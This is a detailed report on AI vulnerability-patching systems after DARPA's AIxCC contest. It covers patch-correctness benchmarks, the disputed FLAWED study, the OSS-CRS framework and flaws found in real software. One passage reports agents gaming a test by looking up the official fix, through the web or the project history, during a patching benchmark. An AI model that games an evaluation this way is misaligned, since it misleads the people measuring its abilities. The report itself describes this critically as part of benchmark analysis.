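About 20% of the plausible patches from the best combinations of model and agent were wrong, compared with about 40% from the weakest. Claude Opus 4.6 made more correct repairs than Opus 4.5, and its plausible patches were clearly more likely to be correct. GPT-5.2 Codex and GPT-5.3 Codex performed similarly, and Gemini 3 Pro repaired about as many flaws with somewhat fewer wrong patches. Both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex did better in GitHub's Copilot than in their own companies' agents. The weakest combination's plausible patches were no more likely to be correct than Claude Code's were in the earlier study.

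### Flaws whose cause lies far from the crash

In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) built a harder test from 213 old flaws in 32 C and C++ projects. They chose flaws whose correct repair lies outside the chain of function calls in the crash report. They also moved each flaw into a newer version of its project and rewrote the surrounding code so that a model could not repeat a fix it remembered. On an existing benchmark of public flaws, about a quarter of the agents' patches had closely matched the developers' own.

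To pass, a patch had to stop other inputs from triggering the same flaw. The patched program also had to pass the project's tests and, on harmless inputs, produce the same output as a correctly patched copy. On average, the 11 agents stopped the original crash in 83.1% of tasks but solved only 45.3%.

| Agent | Stopped the original crash | Solved the task | Wrong among patches that stopped the crash |
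|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 59.2% | 39% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 56.8% | 42% |
| Atlantis | 92.0% | 48.4% | 47% |
| Buttercup | 72.3% | 42.7% | 41% |
| RoboDuck | 46.5% | 29.6% | 36% |

The three contest systems did worse than general agents even though the researchers gave them the same new models. Shen and colleagues partly blame designs that made up for weaknesses in older models. For instance, one of Atlantis's patchers can change only one function per patch. RoboDuck lets the model give up when its confidence is low. This reduces the number of flaws it repairs, but may help explain why it had the lowest share of wrong patches in the table.

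Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task made little difference, increasing Codex's success rate from 59.2% to 61.5%. Sixty-seven of the tasks were not solved by any of the 11 agents.

In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) judged AI-written patches by the tests that the software's own developers had added when they fixed the same flaws. They collected 112 past flaws from 84 projects in C/C++, Go and Rust. The tests check how the program behaves on inputs close to the one that caused the crash.

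| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed the developers' tests | Failed those tests among patches that stopped the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

Patches from Opus 4.7 passed the projects' older tests on 94.6% of the flaws, so those tests caught very little. But the new tests may be too strict in places, since a developer can write a test around one design that rejects a sound alternative.

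Telling the models how to build and test the projects improved their ability to stop crashes more than their ability to repair flaws. When the researchers gave Sonnet 4.0 this information for the C and C++ projects, the share of cases in which it stopped the crash rose from 72% to 92%. The share that passed the developers' tests rose from 28% to 36%, a gain of two flaws out of 25.

### A disputed study of six difficult flaws

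FLAWED, a study by Mierczuk and colleagues at the security software company 1Password, reports the lowest success rate. It tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious flaws disclosed between March and May 2026 in software including the Linux kernel, Chrome and the mail server Exim. The researchers chose flaws whose official fixes had required nontrivial changes in several files, functions or code paths.

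1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives results for 6,080 patches. Each model made 540 attempts per flaw, with varying prompts and working conditions. Some prompts contained wrong information, as a hurried developer's might. The researchers excluded another 400 attempts in which a model appeared to look up the official fix.

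| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Repaired the flaw cleanly | 26.0% |
| Repaired the flaw but wrongly changed the program's behavior | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

With correct guidance, 31% of patches were clean, compared with 15% when the guidance was wrong.

Trail of Bits, which built Buttercup, published a rebuttal. *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* (Wheeler, 2026), an OpenSSF guide, summarizes the rebuttal's main objections: some prompts specified the wrong fix or barred the models from testing their work, and the models ran only at their default reasoning settings. Trail of Bits found that 86% of the 3,067 patches it counted blocked the supplied attack, but warned that blocking one attack is not a full repair.

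Both sides have a stake in the dispute. FLAWED criticizes two patches from an OpenAI program in which Trail of Bits is a partner. Hussain (2026), another critic of FLAWED, points out in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* that everyone who wrote FLAWED came to 1Password from Trail of Bits, where Hussain had also worked.

The 31% figure largely addresses the complaint about misleading guidance, but not the complaints about testing and reasoning settings. The sample also includes many patches but only six flaws, and the success rate varied widely among them. The two models graded each other's patches, and people reviewed cases where the models disagreed, so a mistake that both models missed could be counted as a clean fix. FLAWED provides reasonable evidence that models often fail on difficult flaws under ordinary working conditions, but little evidence about how they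 do on simpler ones.

It also lacks a proper human comparison, as flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* objects. In the two projects where the paper describes the first human fix, that fix was also defective. Shen and colleagues likewise had to discard some official fixes that missed the root cause. A 20% error rate for AI patches may compare better with volunteers' first attempts than with perfect repairs, but none of these studies measured how often volunteers' first attempts are wrong.

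### How patches go wrong

Some patches stop a crash without fixing its cause. Shen and colleagues give an example from mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. Its compiler should pass up to 14 values to a function separately and pack 15 or more into a list. Because of a counting mistake, it sometimes passed 15 values separately. The receiving code then treated the first value as a list and read memory it shouldn't have. An agent added a check that the first value was a list, which stopped the crash. But if that value happens to be a list, the patched program treats its contents as the full set of 15 values and silently computes the wrong answer. The developers instead corrected the count in the compiler.

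Other patches fix only one path to the flaw. In the chemistry library RDKit, Codex's patch enlarged one array just before it would have overflowed, but other inputs could still carry the same bad values into different arrays.

A patch can also remove the flaw but change what the program does. PHP's range() function makes lists of numbers and accepts a mixture of numbers and text, as in range(9.9, '0'). It crashed on one unusual combination of inputs. Le and colleagues describe a defensive patch that raises an error unless both inputs are text. The patch stops the crash and passes PHP's older tests, but it would break websites that rely on mixed inputs. Buttercup stopped an overflow in the network tool nDPI by deleting the whole block of code that extracted details of encrypted connections.

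Less often, the patch adds a new bug. One patch for systemd removed an instruction to release memory, so the program would gradually use more memory.

Finally, the model may lack knowledge that specialists in the program take for granted. Wireshark records a network packet's stated length, which an attacker can set to anything. In Team Atlanta's test, one flaw came from relying on that number, and many agents wrote repairs that still relied on it.

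Team Atlanta sorted its 145 wrong patches by type, and some had more than one. The most common problem was changed behavior, with 55 entries, while 38 were for treating the symptom and 28 for missing or weak checks. Reviewers could not agree on four patches. In PatchBench, the most common failure was instead an incomplete check near the crash, which accounted for 41 of Codex's 81 wrong patches, as one would expect from a test made up of flaws whose cause lies away from the crash.

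### Why the studies disagree

The headline figures for correct repairs range from 26% to 71%, but they don't all measure the same thing. This table shows the share of wrong patches for a strong performer in each study.

| Study | Flaws | Who or what judged the patches | Wrong patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 63 planted flaws | Two experts | 38% of plausible patches |
| Team Atlanta | The same 63 | Hand review | About 20% of plausible patches |
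| Le and colleagues | 112 past flaws | Developers' tests | 33% of patches that stopped the crash |
| Shen and colleagues | 213 flaws with distant causes | Extra inputs, output comparison and project tests | 39% of patches that stopped the crash |
| Mierczuk and colleagues | Six flaws with complex fixes | The two models, with human review of disagreements | 74% of all attempts |

Much of the remaining spread in results comes from differences in how hard the flaws are to fix. Atlantis got 16% of its patches wrong in the contest and 47% wrong in PatchBench, even though it ran on newer models there. The totals for *Prism* imply that it repaired about 90% of the flaws whose fix lay within the crash report's chain of calls, compared with 62% of the rest.

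Stricter checks also find more errors. When Shen and colleagues stopped comparing the program's output on harmless inputs, the agents' average success rate rose by 8.1 percentage points. They read the 18 Codex patches that had failed only this comparison and found that all were wrong. Even with the full set of checks, about 7% of the accepted patches from Codex and Atlantis left part of the cause in place.

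Agents can also look up the official fix during a test. In one trial by Le and colleagues, an agent with web access fetched it within its first four actions after reading the bug description. Another agent found an earlier version of the fix in the project's history. A human developer might reasonably do the same, but no official fix exists yet for a zero-day.

### What catches wrong patches

In PatchBench, extra PoVs exposed about 40% of the wrong patches from Codex and more than half of those from Claude Code. Most of these PoVs came from a fuzzer that starts with the original PoV and explores nearby paths through the program. In ten minutes, it typically found 33 new crashing inputs per flaw, compared with four from ordinary fuzzing.

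A maintainer could run such a fuzzer with only the PoV and the unpatched program. But the researchers used a correct patch to discard crashes with other causes, which a maintainer still looking for one can't do.

The output comparison also relied on a correct patch. When none is available, Shen and colleagues suggest comparing the patched program with the unpatched one. This would reveal accidental changes, but it would also flag changes that a correct repair has to make.

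Choosing among several patches also helps. Team Atlanta gave Copilot, running GPT-5.3 Codex, between three and ten plausible patches for the same flaw and asked it to pick the best without telling it which were correct. On flaws where at least one patch was wrong, its choices were correct more often than any single agent's patches for almost every group size, and tied with the best agent for the rest. Three candidates worked best on average, and adding more raised the cost without reliably improving the result.

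This is stronger evidence for variety than the PatchIsland experiment described earlier, which counted plausible patches without checking whether they were correct. The team suspects that seeing patches side by side makes clumsy or superficial ones easier to spot. But choosing among patches doesn't help when all of them are wrong, and the team tested the method only on the contest's flaws. A small project should still be able to afford three patches and one comparison.

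In response to the FLAWED study, which 1Password published, Anthropic recommended checking patches by running them instead of just reading them, and keeping experts in the software as the final reviewers.

### What a wrong patch costs

Le and colleagues call a patch that stops the known crash but breaks part of a feature "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it gives false assurance. Their claim is stronger when the flaw is not yet under attack, because the maintainer closes the report, people stop investigating, and the published patch shows attackers where to look for whatever it missed. It is too sweeping for a flaw already under attack, where blocking the one known method may give defenders more time.

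If the patch changes the program's behavior, users discover the change. In the invented image library example, a hospital would discover the 64-byte patch's mistake when an older scan failed to open. Staff might then go back to the old version, which still has the flaw.

The risk of accepting a wrong patch grows with each patch a project accepts. If 20% of plausible patches are wrong and the errors are independent, a project that accepts five has a 67% chance of accepting at least one wrong patch. If 39% are wrong, as in PatchBench, the chance is 92%.

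Generating patches is cheap compared with reviewing them. In the FLAWED study, an attempt cost $2.11 with ChatGPT 5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8, so even at a 26% success rate a clean patch would cost only about $8 to $11. A reviewer still has to pick out the clean patch from the other attempts. Zhang and colleagues' experts spent a person-week on each agent's patches, or about 45 minutes per flaw, and they already knew what the flaws were. Mierczuk and colleagues argue that for complex flaws, a reviewer often needs to understand the code well enough to have written the patch.

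A leading AI company can assign engineers to review AI-written patches, and a maintainer who knows the program can review them too, given the time. A hospital or small utility usually has nobody who can, so it would do better to send the maintainer the proof of vulnerability (PoV), with any AI-written patch marked as unreviewed, than to install the patch.

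## What it takes for an outsider to run the released systems

Anyone can download the seven systems, but few people could get them to work. In *OSS-CRS*, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined all seven codebases more than half a year after the contest and found them largely unusable outside the teams that wrote them. Most of them belong to Team Atlanta, and their paper presents their own solution, so they had an interest in showing that one was needed. But others can check their evidence because the code is published.

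### Code written for a cloud that no longer exists

For the final, each team ran its system on virtual machines in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. A virtual machine is a share of a large computer that works like a separate computer. The contest's Azure setup has since shut down, but the published code is still written for it.

Atlantis is the most extreme case. It needs more than 20 virtual machines and about 46 terabytes of storage, and it uses Azure's own software to add machines as it runs. An outsider could rebuild this with an Azure account, but it would be expensive. Atlantis's cloud computing cost $73,900 in the final, or about $500 an hour.

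Chin and colleagues also found that each team had built its own supporting software to track LLM spending, choose between models, rebuild programs and test patches. Five teams used the same open-source tool, LiteLLM, to pass requests to the models, but each wrote its own budget controls on top. Because of this duplication, whenever an AI company changes how programs call its models, someone has to update each system separately.

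In a May talk also titled *OSS-CRS*, Chin (2026) described the seven systems' code repositories as largely unmaintained. Two were active, three showed no activity, and the owners of the other two had archived them, making them read-only.

The last barrier was that a part from one system wouldn't work in another without changes. Someone who wanted to combine Atlantis's fuzzers with Buttercup's patcher would have had to rewrite one to fit the other. The researchers who tested PatchIsland ran into this problem when they separated two rival patchers from the systems they belonged to.

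After the contest, Trail of Bits, Theori and the FuzzingBrain team released standalone versions of their systems that run on one machine, and Shellphish published a guide to running Artiphishell locally. Atlantis, BugBuster and Lacrosse had no local version when Chin and colleagues checked.

### How OSS-CRS runs the parts on one machine

OSS-CRS is a free framework for running parts of these systems on an ordinary computer. It puts each part in one or more containers, which package a program with everything it needs and separate it from the rest of the machine. The user supplies a project in OSS-Fuzz's format and a configuration file that lists the parts to run and sets the processor cores, memory and LLM budget in dollars for each.

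The user then types three commands for the invented image library. The first, "prepare", builds the analysis tools' containers, which the user can keep for other projects. The second, "build-target", compiles the library in the forms the tools need, such as one copy with a sanitizer and another that records coverage. The third, "run", starts all the tools at once and stops them at the time limit.

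Suppose the user chooses an LLM seed writer, a fuzzer and a patcher. Each saves its results in its own folder, and OSS-CRS copies them to a shared folder that the others check. The fuzzer takes the seed writer's image files from there, and if one leads to a crash, the patcher takes the PoV. To test a patch, OSS-CRS restores a saved copy of the compiled library, applies the patch and recompiles only the code it affects. The patcher can then rerun the PoV and the library's tests.

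The parts share only files, so one can crash without stopping the others. OSS-CRS still has some shared services, including the one that copies files, and a failure in one of these could affect every part. This happened to Lacrosse when its central machine failed.

OSS-CRS stores identical files only once, but it originally kept every PoV whose contents differed, even if they all triggered the same flaw. Lacrosse's similar rule had produced many duplicates in the final. By early May, OSS-CRS had added a triage mode that groups related crashes before patching, according to OpenSSF's *Meeting Notes* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenSSF listed triage tools from Atlantis, RoboDuck and ClusterFuzz, Google's system for managing large fuzzing runs.

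To enforce the spending cap, a gateway handles all LLM requests, adds up what each part of the system has spent, and rejects further requests once the budget runs out. Chin and colleagues warn that without such controls, a single run can cost more than $1,000 an hour. A fuzzer can keep working after the budget runs out, but an LLM agent can't, so a low cap may end the most useful part of a search early.

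Moving parts of Atlantis into OSS-CRS took about three person-days for Atlantis-Multilang, more than four for Atlantis-C and about one for Atlantis-Java. Adding Claude Code as a patcher took about another day. But the researchers already knew Atlantis well, and they left out some difficult components, including concolic execution, which had contributed only 1.7% of Atlantis's results in the contest. An outsider would probably need longer to move an unfamiliar system.

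By April 20, 2026, the project had added bug-finding parts from all seven finalists, according to OpenSSF. This table combines data from the March study and the project's registry, which listed 39 components in May.

| System | Local version from its team | Parts available in OSS-CRS |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | None | Five bug finders, three patchers, triage and seed filtering |
| Buttercup | Standalone version | Seed generator |
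| RoboDuck | Standalone version | Bug finder and triage |
| FuzzingBrain | Standalone version | Bug finder |
| Artiphishell | Setup guide | Seven bug-finding parts |
| BugBuster | None | Seed generator and directed fuzzer |
| Lacrosse | None | Seed generator |

The only patchers in the OpenSSF registry that come from a finalist are MultiRetrieval, Prism and Vincent, all from Atlantis. The other patchers are general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Someone who wants Buttercup's patcher still has to run Buttercup's standalone version.

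### One machine, one day and $50

Chin and colleagues tested the ported parts of Atlantis on eight open-source projects, using a machine with 32 processor cores and 128 gigabytes of memory. For each project, the bug finder ran on half the machine for up to 24 hours, with a $50 limit on LLM spending. The 24-hour limit allowed about 2% of the processor time planned for a full Atlantis scan in the final. At the cloud price used earlier, 5 cents per core-hour, renting the whole machine for a day would cost about $38, so each project would cost at most about $88, including LLMs.

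The March version of the paper reports ten previously unknown flaws, three of them high-severity. The version that Chin and colleagues presented in August 2026 at WOOT, a security conference, reports seven flaws in six projects, one of them high-severity. Its abstract doesn't explain the change. In March, six of the ten reports were still awaiting a first response from maintainers, who may have later rejected some of them. The August figure is safer to use.

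If the same eight searches found those seven flaws, each flaw cost at most about $100 in computing and LLM fees, which many small projects could afford. That figure leaves out the researchers' time, including the time they spent reviewing every patch by hand and reporting each flaw in the way the project preferred.

The test also doesn't show how much Atlantis contributed, because the researchers don't report running a plain fuzzer on the same projects for comparison. Some of the projects had been through years of heavy fuzzing, but others were new to OSS-Fuzz, and even a basic fuzzer might have found something in those. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) reports that Team Atlanta has also used OSS-CRS more widely and had found 25 flaws in 16 projects by spring 2026.

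Georgia Tech says the ported Atlantis is compatible with laptops. The sample configuration for Atlantis-Multilang sets an LLM budget of $100 and uses nine cores and 32 gigabytes of memory, which a powerful laptop can provide. But Atlantis itself gets only five of those cores and 16 gigabytes of the memory. It had 16 cores and 64 gigabytes in the test, so a laptop might find fewer flaws in the same time.

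### Software the systems can't search

OSS-CRS works only with projects packaged for OSS-Fuzz. The ported Atlantis parts handle only C, C++ and Java, which leaves out the many web applications written in JavaScript, Python or PHP.

Each project also needs at least one harness. The organizers left five projects unscored in the final because the projects lacked harnesses. Two of these were FreeRTOS, an operating system for small devices, and lwIP, which lets such devices communicate over a network. Hospitals and utilities own a lot of equipment that runs this kind of software.

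In June 2026, OpenSSF discussed a way for OSS-CRS to generate missing harnesses, with a first version based on Claude Code. This could help the systems reach more code in a project that is already packaged, but it would not package a new one. Someone would still have to check the harnesses, because a harness can cause crashes that don't correspond to real flaws if it calls a function in a way that no real program would.

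A hospital usually can't search the commercial products it buys for flaws because it doesn't have their source code. The supplier would have to do the search and the packaging it requires.

### The skills an operator needs

A first run is fairly simple. In its quick-start guide, OpenSSF shows how to run an ordinary fuzzer on the XML library libxml2 with three commands and no LLM account. The LLM-based parts require either API keys from AI companies or a model on the user's own server.

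The user also has to be comfortable with Linux and with Docker, the software that runs the containers. The setup check described by OpenSSF tests whether Linux will enforce the limits on processors and memory, and reports the results in terms that only an experienced administrator is likely to understand. The standalone version of FuzzingBrain has similar requirements. According to its *Quickstart*, it is fully supported on Linux and partly supported on Macs, while Windows users have to run it inside a Linux environment.

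Setting up a useful search takes more judgment. In Chin's talk, the operator's choices include which parts and models to run, the time limit, each part's share of the budget and which harness to test. The last choice is easy for a project with one harness, but Wireshark has 47. In July 2026, after a bug-finding campaign, a contributor to OpenSSF's working group listed features that OSS-CRS lacked, including automatic target selection and the ability to resume an interrupted campaign. Users can partly work around the inability to resume by starting a new run with the results of an earlier one, as OpenSSF's *OSS-CRS Documentation* explains.

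Some test results can help an outsider choose which parts to run. OpenSSF's *CRSBench* is a collection of 315 known flaws, some planted and some real, for testing anything that runs in OSS-CRS. In a test on 304 of them, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 and basic instructions found 244, while plain fuzzing found 80. Each had three attempts per task, with 16 cores for up to eight hours. Fuzzing found only six flaws that the agent missed, according to OpenSSF's *CRSBench Results*, and the agent's LLM fees averaged $17.07 per attempt.

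A small project with some money for LLM fees might therefore start with a general agent and add a finalist's tools only if the agent gets stuck. The results don't show which is better, because they don't include any finalist's complete system.

Even with a well-chosen setup, someone still has to check the reports and patches. Diecks says OpenSSF will help check them before they reach maintainers. This could help a volunteer or a small hospital supplier more than easier installation would, if OpenSSF can find enough qualified reviewers.

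### Dependence on commercial models

OSS-CRS removed the need for the contest's cloud, but most of the systems' LLM components were still built around commercial models. In the final, about 94% of LLM spending went to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Zhang and colleagues. Anthropic alone received about 70%, based on their figures for each team. Buttercup spent $20,600 of its $21,100 on Anthropic's models, while RoboDuck spent most of its money on OpenAI's.

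Two teams fine-tuned open-weight models, or trained them further for a particular task, but only Team Atlanta used the result in the final, and its patchers otherwise used commercial models. Teams had little reason to do more in the contest because they had free credits for commercial models, and training their own would have been expensive and less predictable.

The published Atlantis-Multilang configuration still names at least nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. AI companies regularly retire old models, so a fixed list will eventually stop working. OSS-CRS lets users replace any model on the list with another, including an open-weight model on their own server, without changing the system's code.

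A replacement model may not work as well, because the teams designed their instructions and workflows around particular models. For example, RoboDuck's filter for suspected flaws would not work as designed with a model service that doesn't report the probability of each answer.

Since May 2026, users have been able to run the Claude Code components through an ordinary Claude subscription instead of paying for each request, though they still depend on Anthropic. Subscription requests bypass the gateway, so the OSS-CRS spending cap doesn't apply to them.

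### Tests with open-weight models

The best available test of an open-weight model in OSS-CRS used general coding agents, not the finalists' systems. In OpenSSF's CRSBench results, five agents tried to find and then repair 51 flaws from the contest's final. Each agent had three attempts, and a flaw counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model tested.

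| Agent and model | Flaws found, of 51 | Found and repaired | LLM fees per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 | 47 | 42 | $9.52 |
| OpenCode with GLM-5.1 | 43 | 35 | $1.73 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3 Flash | 31 | 29 | $1.55 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4-mini | 30 | 28 | $1.15 |
| Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23 | 16 | $0.91 |

GLM-5.1 solved 83% as many flaws as Opus 4.6 for 18% of the price. It also did better than the three cheaper commercial models, which are the more likely alternatives for a volunteer. The choice of model mattered more for finding flaws than for repairing them. Depending on the model, the agents found 45% to 92% of the flaws and repaired 70% to 94% of those they found.

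The models' training data may have included some of the flaws used in each CRSBench test. In this test, the automatic checks may also have passed some incorrect patches. The companies' models ran in different agent software, which could explain part of the gap.

A small organization may not be able to run an open-weight model on its own computers. Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* puts GLM-5.2, a later version, at roughly 750 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model. At one byte each, they would fill about 750 gigabytes of memory, far more than a laptop has. Most small users would have to pay a hosting company to run such a model. They would still be more independent than with a commercial model, because they could switch hosts if the first one raised its prices or closed.

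Smaller models can run locally, which matters to a supplier that doesn't want to send private source code to an AI company. In June 2026, the security consultancy SRLabs ran a small open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on a Mac laptop to review a financial app and a voting app. The model reported about as many findings as Claude Opus 4.6 and other much larger models, though they may have differed in how many real flaws they found. SRLabs concluded that local models work best alongside leading cloud models.

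## Flaws found and fixed in real software since the contest

The finalist teams report that their systems have found more than 100 real flaws since the contest, and that maintainers have fixed at least 45 of them. These flaws were in software that people use, unlike the ones planted for the contest. But many maintainers now get more reports than they can handle. Nobody has published figures on how many of the repairs have reached hospitals or utilities.

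### Three counts of the final's real flaws

The final's programs were altered copies of real ones, so the systems could also find flaws that nobody had planted, and all seven did. In the 2024 semifinal, the systems had found only one such flaw.

DARPA announced 18 real flaws on August 8, 2025, six in C and 12 in Java, along with 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues, working later from the contest's database, list 25 flaws in ten projects, 12 of them patched. Woeste, who works for the nonprofit Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), gives 27, the number of issues that Ada Logics, a company experienced in fuzzing, reproduced for OSTIF.

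None of the three explains the differences. DARPA's figure is probably the lowest because the checking had barely begun. Duplicates may account for the remaining differences. Nine of the 25 flaws are in PDFBox and three are arithmetic overflows in shadowsocks-libev, and careful people could disagree about how many distinct flaws such crashes represent.

Most of the 25 flaws look fairly minor. The 15 in Java mostly make a program run out of memory or nest function calls so deeply that it stops. Of the ten in C, four are arithmetic overflows and only two are buffer overflows, one in curl and one in Wireshark. A crash can still matter, for example on a server running healthcare-data-harmonization, which converts patient records and had one of the 25 flaws. The systems found nothing in the final's other two medical projects. They also found no real flaws in the very large code changes that the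 organizers had included solely so the systems could look for them.

Some of the 27 issues were not security problems. Apache POI's threat model, the project's statement of which attacks it tries to prevent, includes a warning to users to "expect any type of Exception when processing documents", so a file that only causes an exception doesn't count as a security flaw there. Other issues were real, but the projects had already fixed them. OSS-Fuzz had already found one more, which the affected project had not yet fixed.

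Apart from that single case, Woeste doesn't say how many issues fell into each group. The account names six affected projects, which contain only ten of the 25 flaws on Zhang and colleagues' list. Most of the other 15 are in PDFBox and POI. Maintainers could therefore have treated well under 27 of the new findings as security flaws.

The teams may deserve some credit for the early fixes. Woeste thinks teams had given their new harnesses to projects before Ada Logics finished checking, and that the harnesses then exposed the same flaws. A harness can keep testing new code long after the team that wrote it has left, so it may be more useful to a volunteer than a single report.

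### The record since August 2025

The extra $1.4 million from DARPA and ARPA-H paid for a round of searches in real software. Each finalist could earn up to $200,000, with a maximum of $10,000 per project. DARPA reviewed the teams' proposals and followed how they dealt with maintainers. The round ended in March 2026. By then, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 commercial and open-source projects, including Android, Linux, SQLite and the data store Redis, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. DARPA awarded $830,000 of the money, an average of $10,000 per flaw, though this is the reward and not the cost of the search.

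Some teams have also published their own totals. They probably overlap with the paid round, so the rows below shouldn't be added together.

| Work | Found | Confirmed by maintainers | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid round, all teams, to March 2026 | 83 in more than 30 projects | No figure | No figure |
| FuzzingBrain, to February 2026 | 62 in 26 projects | 43 | 36 |
| Team Atlanta, using OSS-CRS | 25 in 16 projects | 17 | 9 |
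| 42-b3yond-6ug | 22 | No figure | No figure |

Maintainers confirmed 69% of FuzzingBrain's findings and 68% of Team Atlanta's. They had fixed 84% of FuzzingBrain's confirmed flaws but only 53% of Team Atlanta's. Fixes for Team Atlanta's other eight confirmed flaws were in progress, so the gap may close.

The FuzzingBrain team picked widely used programs with gaps in their fuzzing and had an LLM write new harnesses for them, a job the organizers had done for the finalists in the contest. The team then ran ordinary fuzzing on each target, typically for more than 20 hours. Before reporting a crash, it checked that the harness had called the program correctly and had not skipped a safeguard that real inputs would have to pass. The team estimated that fewer than 5% of its findings were false.

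The team rated four of the flaws critical and 18 high. One of the serious ones was in simdutf, a text-conversion library used by Node.js, a common platform for running web servers. The simdutf maintainers responded promptly and released a corrected version.

Other entries matter less. The list credits the team with finding six flaws in the printing system CUPS, but judging by their names, two of these appear to be mistakes in fuzzing harnesses, which ordinary users never run.

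A few of the flaws found are ones the contest's systems could not have proved, such as an authentication bypass when curl reuses a connection and an unsafe redirect in the CUPS login process. Neither flaw has to cause a crash or trigger a sanitizer.

FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign* adds newer finds in OpenSSL, OpenCV, libpng and V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. The OpenSSL flaw had been in the code for 25 years, though the team rates its severity as low. Maintainers had fixed it and the minor OpenCV flaw. Two reports that the team rates as high severity, for the image library libheif and the data-format library RapidJSON, had not yet been confirmed.

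The 25 flaws that Team Atlanta found include some in PHP, which runs many websites, and U-Boot, which starts up many embedded devices. The 42-b3yond-6ug team found 12 in the Linux kernel and related components and ten in other programs, such as Mosquitto, which passes messages between small devices. Carney, who managed the contest for DARPA, told Cybersecurity Dive that some of the kernel flaws could have let attackers cripple devices common in infrastructure. Diecks said on OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) that the kernel's developers had accepted some of the team's reports and patches. The team scored with only three patches in the final, and its later findings support the view that its submission error hid a capable system.

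Theori has used its system, now called Xint, to find flaws in the databases Redis, PostgreSQL and MariaDB, as well as in Python, Linux, and XNU, the core of Apple's operating systems. It hasn't said how many it has found. Theori sells Xint, so these results may depend on improvements that aren't in the free RoboDuck download.

The work closest to hospitals is a partnership between Trail of Bits and the US Department of Health and Human Services to find flaws in medical devices. A Trail of Bits engineer said the company had fixed many flaws but, again, gave no number. Buttercup reads source code, but the software in such devices usually comes as binary code. The company therefore had to build an entirely new system, and a hospital that downloaded Buttercup could not repeat the work.

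Trail of Bits has had many more fixes merged, 466 in all, through a joint program with OpenAI. But *Introducing Patch the Planet* (Trail of Bits, 2026) explains that the program uses OpenAI's newest models and dozens of Trail of Bits engineers.

### What the teams' own records leave out

The teams chose where to search and had an incentive to publicize their successes. FuzzingBrain looked for projects that had gaps in their fuzzing and maintainers who welcomed outside reports. It would probably have found fewer flaws in well-tested code and waited longer for replies from less welcoming maintainers.

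Failed searches are also missing. FuzzingBrain gives 26 as both the number of projects it tested and the number in which it found flaws. Either it found flaws in every project, or the team left out the projects where it found none. A maintainer deciding whether to run such a tool needs to know how often it finds nothing, because those runs cost money too.

None of these records includes the money or staff time spent finding the flaws. Test runs such as the one by Chin and colleagues, which set a fixed budget for each of eight projects, are more useful for planning, even though they are much smaller and the researchers picked the projects.

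No one ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same targets for comparison. The most informative test of FuzzingBrain would be to run the same fuzzers with and without the LLM's harnesses. Some of the flaws might have turned up as soon as anyone, human or LLM, wrote a harness for the neglected code.

The fixes are the strongest evidence, because someone outside the team decided that the code needed changing. But maintainers also fix bugs that no attacker could use, so 45 fixes don't amount to 45 prevented attacks. Maintainers may also write their own patches instead of using the system's, so the number of fixed flaws doesn't measure how often the systems' patches are correct.

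### More reports than maintainers can read

In January 2026, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, permanently ended the project's payments for reported flaws. Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, attributes the decision to a large number of poor AI-generated reports. By the spring, the reports had improved but were still arriving in large numbers. Christopher Robinson, OpenSSF's chief security architect, links the improvement to new security programs and models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and says Stenberg and others now see the value of AI tools for finding flaws.

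Good reports can be just as hard to keep up with. In May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, described the kernel's private security mailing list as "almost entirely unmanageable". He blamed duplicate reports from people who had found the same flaws with the same AI tools. The OpenSSL team, whose software encrypts much of the internet's traffic, told Poireault that messages to its security inbox had risen from about nine a month to about 70.

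CNCF, the foundation that hosts the cloud software Kubernetes, says a single report can take hours or days to evaluate. If each of OpenSSL's 70 messages took four hours, evaluating them would take nearly two full-time workers, before anyone wrote a fix. Many maintainers do this work in their spare time.

CNCF divides the work into four stages: scanning for flaws, sorting the reports, writing and releasing fixes, and installing them. Nearly all the attention has gone to scanning. In April 2026, many projects were already stuck on sorting, and Kubernetes, which has more elaborate procedures than most, was also beginning to get stuck on fixes. CNCF expects the backlog to move to each later stage in turn. If so, a free tool that only finds more flaws could make things worse for volunteers who are already behind.

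A convincing vulnerability report can be wrong. CNCF has seen some demonstrations that don't compile and others that copy part of a project's code into a separate program and attack the copy, which doesn't show that the real program is vulnerable. A proof of vulnerability (PoV) from one of the finalists' systems is easier to check because it runs the project's own code.

The finalists' systems also write patches, which ought to be another advantage. In late 2025, the volunteers behind the video software FFmpeg complained that Google was reporting flaws found by AI without supplying patches. FuzzingBrain's team says that the fastest way to get a flaw fixed is to send a clear report with a small example and a proposed patch. The CUPS maintainers were grateful for the team's patches and the extra harnesses that came with them.

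Diecks recalls that some other projects found it too aggressive when a team introduced itself by submitting an AI-written patch directly for merging. Members of OpenSSF's working group suggested first opening an issue that explains how the system found the flaw, with the patch attached for consideration. For a serious flaw, that issue would have to be private, or attackers could read it too.

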